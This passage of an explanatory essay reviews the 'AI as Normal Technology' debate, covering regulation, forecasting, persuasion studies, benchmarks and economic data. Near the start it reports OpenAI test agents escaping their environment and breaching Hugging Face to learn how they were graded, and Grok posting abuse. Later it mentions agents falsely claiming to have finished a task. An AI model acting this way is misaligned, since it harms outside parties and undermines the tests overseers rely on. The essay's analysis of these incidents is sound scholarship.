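Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch badly behaved AI. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it before anyone let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that any system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense "would fail these earlier tests", and they regard such testing as a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

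In July 2025 the social network X updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, with an instruction to avoid political correctness. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project describes the update as untested and considers this the failure that Narayanan and Kapoor had said early tests would catch.

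Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the episode was an early test, which Grok failed in public, since a chatbot that posts abuse is not running anything important. But by their account, a system that fails should not move on to more important work. Grok's developer, xAI, was one of the four companies that signed contracts with the US Defense Department that same summer.

A more serious case followed a year later, in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident in late August (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

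Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that the model was unreleased and that OpenAI had turned off its safeguards for the test. Nobody had yet adopted it for minor work, let alone important work, so the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on had not begun. The agents were also trying to get round the evaluation, which is a problem for an argument that relies on tests to reveal bad behaviour.

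Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded much of this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they write that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities across fields, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

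Kapoor and Narayanan now look for a position between security practitioners and safety researchers. The practitioners mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while the safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but they do not think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They call for better methods, tools that put existing research to use, and changes inside companies to ensure that people use them. They also want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They still expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control rather than alignment, and they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would instead defend against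 specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incident supports their view. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This fits their "continuity hypothesis", that people should get warnings well before a catastrophe. Hugging Face did notice the attack, and disclosed on 16 July that an unidentified AI system had breached it. Five days later, OpenAI said the system was its own. But agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the known incidents, so a series of clumsy failures is weak evidence that the most dangerous failures will be clumsy too.

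The claim about early tests has done badly as a forecast of how companies behave, though few people oppose it as a standard for how they should behave. The AI Futures Project writes that it also hopes for careful companies and long deliberation, but wants to be prepared for a different world.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

If companies do not take precautions on their own, governments have to decide what to require. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build society's resilience to harm. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Such attempts include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

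They admit that keeping AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it, would help if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control. But it would also give a few people too much power and weaken everyone else's defences against people who use AI for terrorism or to undermine democracy. If many products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would also spread to every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously encourage open models and prepare to change course if AI doesn't develop as the pair expect.

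Thompson calls "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, and he thinks the economic evidence fits it: in May 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he considers AI's dangers abnormal, because new abilities in fields such as hacking and biology can surprise even the developers. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

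Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three marks:

- The intervention is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse.
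- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without all three, and the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

The reply also includes an admission that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, even though slow diffusion limits its effect on jobs. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Growth and unemployment figures are therefore weak evidence of how safe AI is, and Thompson can accept the thesis's economic claims without accepting the rest.

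Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism about defence on the history of software. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws. Anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defence, though for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. The American government also once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later executive decisions undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

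Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, but building them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. By September 2026 they were less confident about the balance between attack and defence. They wrote that AI agents could plausibly upset that balance in cybersecurity and that the evidence already justified urgent action.

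Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws. To defend against biological attacks, they recommend screening purchases of synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected such work because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They also doubt that the federal government is competent to do it. This weakens their case, because they reject nonproliferation partly as impractical and then rely on a government that they describe as bad at the alternative. They answer that governments will need the same skills for every later technology.

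Hugging Face's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions can deprive defenders of the tools they need. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models against its attackers and had to turn to Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. But the attack had come from OpenAI, the kind of company that would keep its powerful models if governments limited AI to a few developers.

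The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are attacking a straw man. It says that very few safety groups, possibly none, want to ban open models while sparing companies, and that most attempts at regulation have protected open-source projects. It expects companies' AI to become dangerous long before open models do. It argues that nonproliferation in practice mostly means rules for companies or treaties between countries, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down or to limit rogue states' access to chips. It also doubts that spreading AI widely helps a government respond to a shock. For instance, tightening sanctions on terrorist groups is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

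The objection rebuts the charge that safety groups would give a few corporations control of AI, but it does not solve the problem of enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of nonproliferation includes limits on chips, and if a company withholds a dangerous capability, an open model may have it months later.

Some critics support resilience without accepting the forecast behind it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control "deeply wrong" but suggests that their policies may be right. It argues that if AI is abnormal, it would be even riskier for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

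The two sides still disagree about how much a delay of a few months would help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release, which they rank low on their scale of extraordinary measures, could give defenders time to prepare. Delay can therefore support resilience if hospitals and power companies use those months to repair their systems.

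## What do both sides agree on, and how have their predictions held up?

Both sides also support measures other than testing before release. In July 2025 CSET held a two-day workshop at which Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini drafted an article about this, and Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, helped rewrite it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

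The agreement depends on the definition of strong AGI, which is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well, but faster and cheaper. The AI 2027 team accepts that AI will be a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, which is the clearest test they have offered. They don't expect this to happen, because they think developing strong AGI will require a slow feedback loop with the real world as well as laboratory work.

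Both sides want developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Neither would let today's AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, government decisions or other critical systems on its own. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both consider dangerous. Transparency is useful whether or not such an explosion happens, so people with incompatible forecasts can support it.

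All of them also think that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagree about how long other forms of control would work without alignment.

The table compares their joint forecasts, and two from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: in geopolitical forecasting, "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" | The best AI systems are about level with expert forecasters | No |
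| Essay: the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | AI beats experts in text conversations, but few tests involve self-interest | No |
| Joint: it is "possible" that AI will saturate the main 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Scores on even newer tests are rising very fast | Not yet, but ahead of schedule |
| Joint: in early 2029, "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science" | AI has proved major theorems | Wrong for mathematics |
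| Joint: at the end of 2029, AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight | Agents are much better but still fail often | No |
| Joint: before strong AGI, research progress "will accelerate, but not dramatically so" | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | Probably wrong |

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as two tasks in which they think people are already close to the best possible performance. They call the remaining error "irreducible error", which no skill can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance.

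The AI Futures Project conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement may be small, but it again objected to treating human performance as the ceiling. The best forecasters known in 1980 were professional pundits. By 2010 they were "superforecasters", the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by scoring their predictions, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters.

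Several AI systems have now caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the July 2026 results showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores that autumn as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for an ordinary person. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100. Even the best forecasters are therefore far from perfect, but the scores don't show how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

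The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

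The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

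In August 2026, AI held first place and four other top-ten places in a more open Metaculus tournament. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, cites this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* as one reason for abandoning an earlier view that AI could not compete, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He considers it untested on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

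The prediction has held so far, since nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a good human team. But the evidence doesn't yet favour Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for making it. AI would match human teams at some point whether it was about to hit a ceiling or would keep improving without limit. If the ceiling is close to the human level, the bots should now stop improving, but one season with little change is too short to tell.

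### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

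The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

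This counts against the idea that people were already close to the limit of persuasion. They were limited by how fast they could write, and AI can write faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a debater with an AI to draft messages might catch up, but then the advantage would come from the AI.

However, their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, not about changing their minds on a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The donors gave up their own money, but the sum was tiny and many may have been glad to help.

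When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people had not agreed to. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage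 point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Their conclusion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that obstacles outside the model limit its effects. But a chatbot that argues about one policy only when it comes up may get few chances to do so. This experiment did not ask people to act against their interests either.

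Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections and found hardly any. When one campaign sent voters chatbot messages, only 1.7% replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, of which Republicans spent about 90%, and Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. That comparison doesn't prove much, because too many things affect an election result and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades people in conversation. The low reply rate is better evidence that getting people's attention is the hard part.

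Testing the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it might require deceiving people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People who see the reasons clearly will seldom agree to harm themselves, and researchers cannot ethically trick participants into serious losses. Fraud cases may therefore provide better evidence than experiments.

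### Benchmarks, proofs and everyday tasks

The joint article in Asterisk said that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or exceed expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It said this could even be true of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and that a single system might do it without separate tuning for each test.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's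 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The standard scores fit the forecast's terms better, because it ruled out special tuning. They fall short of saturation, but the forecast still has one or two years to run.

Both sides expected this, so it doesn't settle their disagreement about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure well what people take them to measure. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 agrees that there is a gap between benchmarks and useful work, but considers it smaller.

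The Remote Labor Index measures that gap more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same model scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap. But the best reported score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, which gives little reason to think the gap will last for decades.

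The joint article's forecast about science has done worse. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

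Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is weaker evidence of independence than the Erdős result. If mathematics counts as a science, the forecast has therefore failed, more than two years early. But Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are weakest in mathematics, because a proof needs no patients or factories and a computer can check it. The forecast could still turn out right for sciences that depend on experiments.

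The authors wrote that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They were thinking of rare but spectacular failures, such as an agent that gets lost on the page and then claims to have made the booking. In December 2026 OpenAI offered people paying $20 a month agents that can shop and send email, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, but that doesn't show the agents are reliable. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the authors said only that failure would not surprise them much. Even agents that booked flights perfectly in 2029 would not contradict it.

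### AI research and the AI 2027 timelines

Predictions about recursive self-improvement (RSI) are harder to score because the two best pieces of evidence measure different things. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as an early result from CRUX, their own programme for testing AI on long, messy tasks, and say the reviewers' verdict was unambiguous. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and its performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

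Two questions are a small sample, and reviewers who have their own answer may judge a different approach harshly. The result also dates from July, and models have improved since. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, and those repeats will be more informative than the first attempt.

The evidence for acceleration comes from METR, the independent monitoring group that judged that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

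The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it.

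The two studies are compatible, because AI could double the speed of well-defined work while people still choose the questions and recognise a good answer. This is roughly how Narayanan describes the division of labour. But the joint article also predicted that automating parts of AI research would not dramatically speed up the whole before strong AGI. Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling caused by AI as "dramatic" acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic has said only that it may cross the threshold imminently.

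Faster research is not in itself a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds of strong AGI by 2028, and Lifland and Larsen by 2031. By November 2025, events and a better model had pushed those dates back to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) brought them sharply forward. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down.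 They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these authors publish numbers that others can hold them to, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have avoided giving dates for transformative AI. But a forecast that moves several years in each direction within 20 months also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such probabilities have weak foundations. The latest revision relies mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. It has also narrowed what the two sides agree on, since in November 2025 everyone involved still thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

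### The American economy

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is faster than the average growth Thompson had cited in May, but it is weak evidence about the benefits of using AI, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anybody later does useful work with it.

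Productivity is a better measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow effects. But even the high estimate in their essay, a gain of 0.875 percentage points from using AI at work, would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity growth.

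White-collar employment has been weaker. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. About 700,000 had disappeared since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The shortfall came from employers not hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. AI is unlikely to explain the start of the decline, because it came only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised anything around AI. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are also plausible causes. The size of the shortfall also depends on assuming the old trend would have continued.

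These figures can't yet show which view is right, because both sides predicted slow productivity growth in 2026. AI 2027 also expected that, until strong AGI arrived, AI would spread gradually through the economy and most people would keep their jobs.
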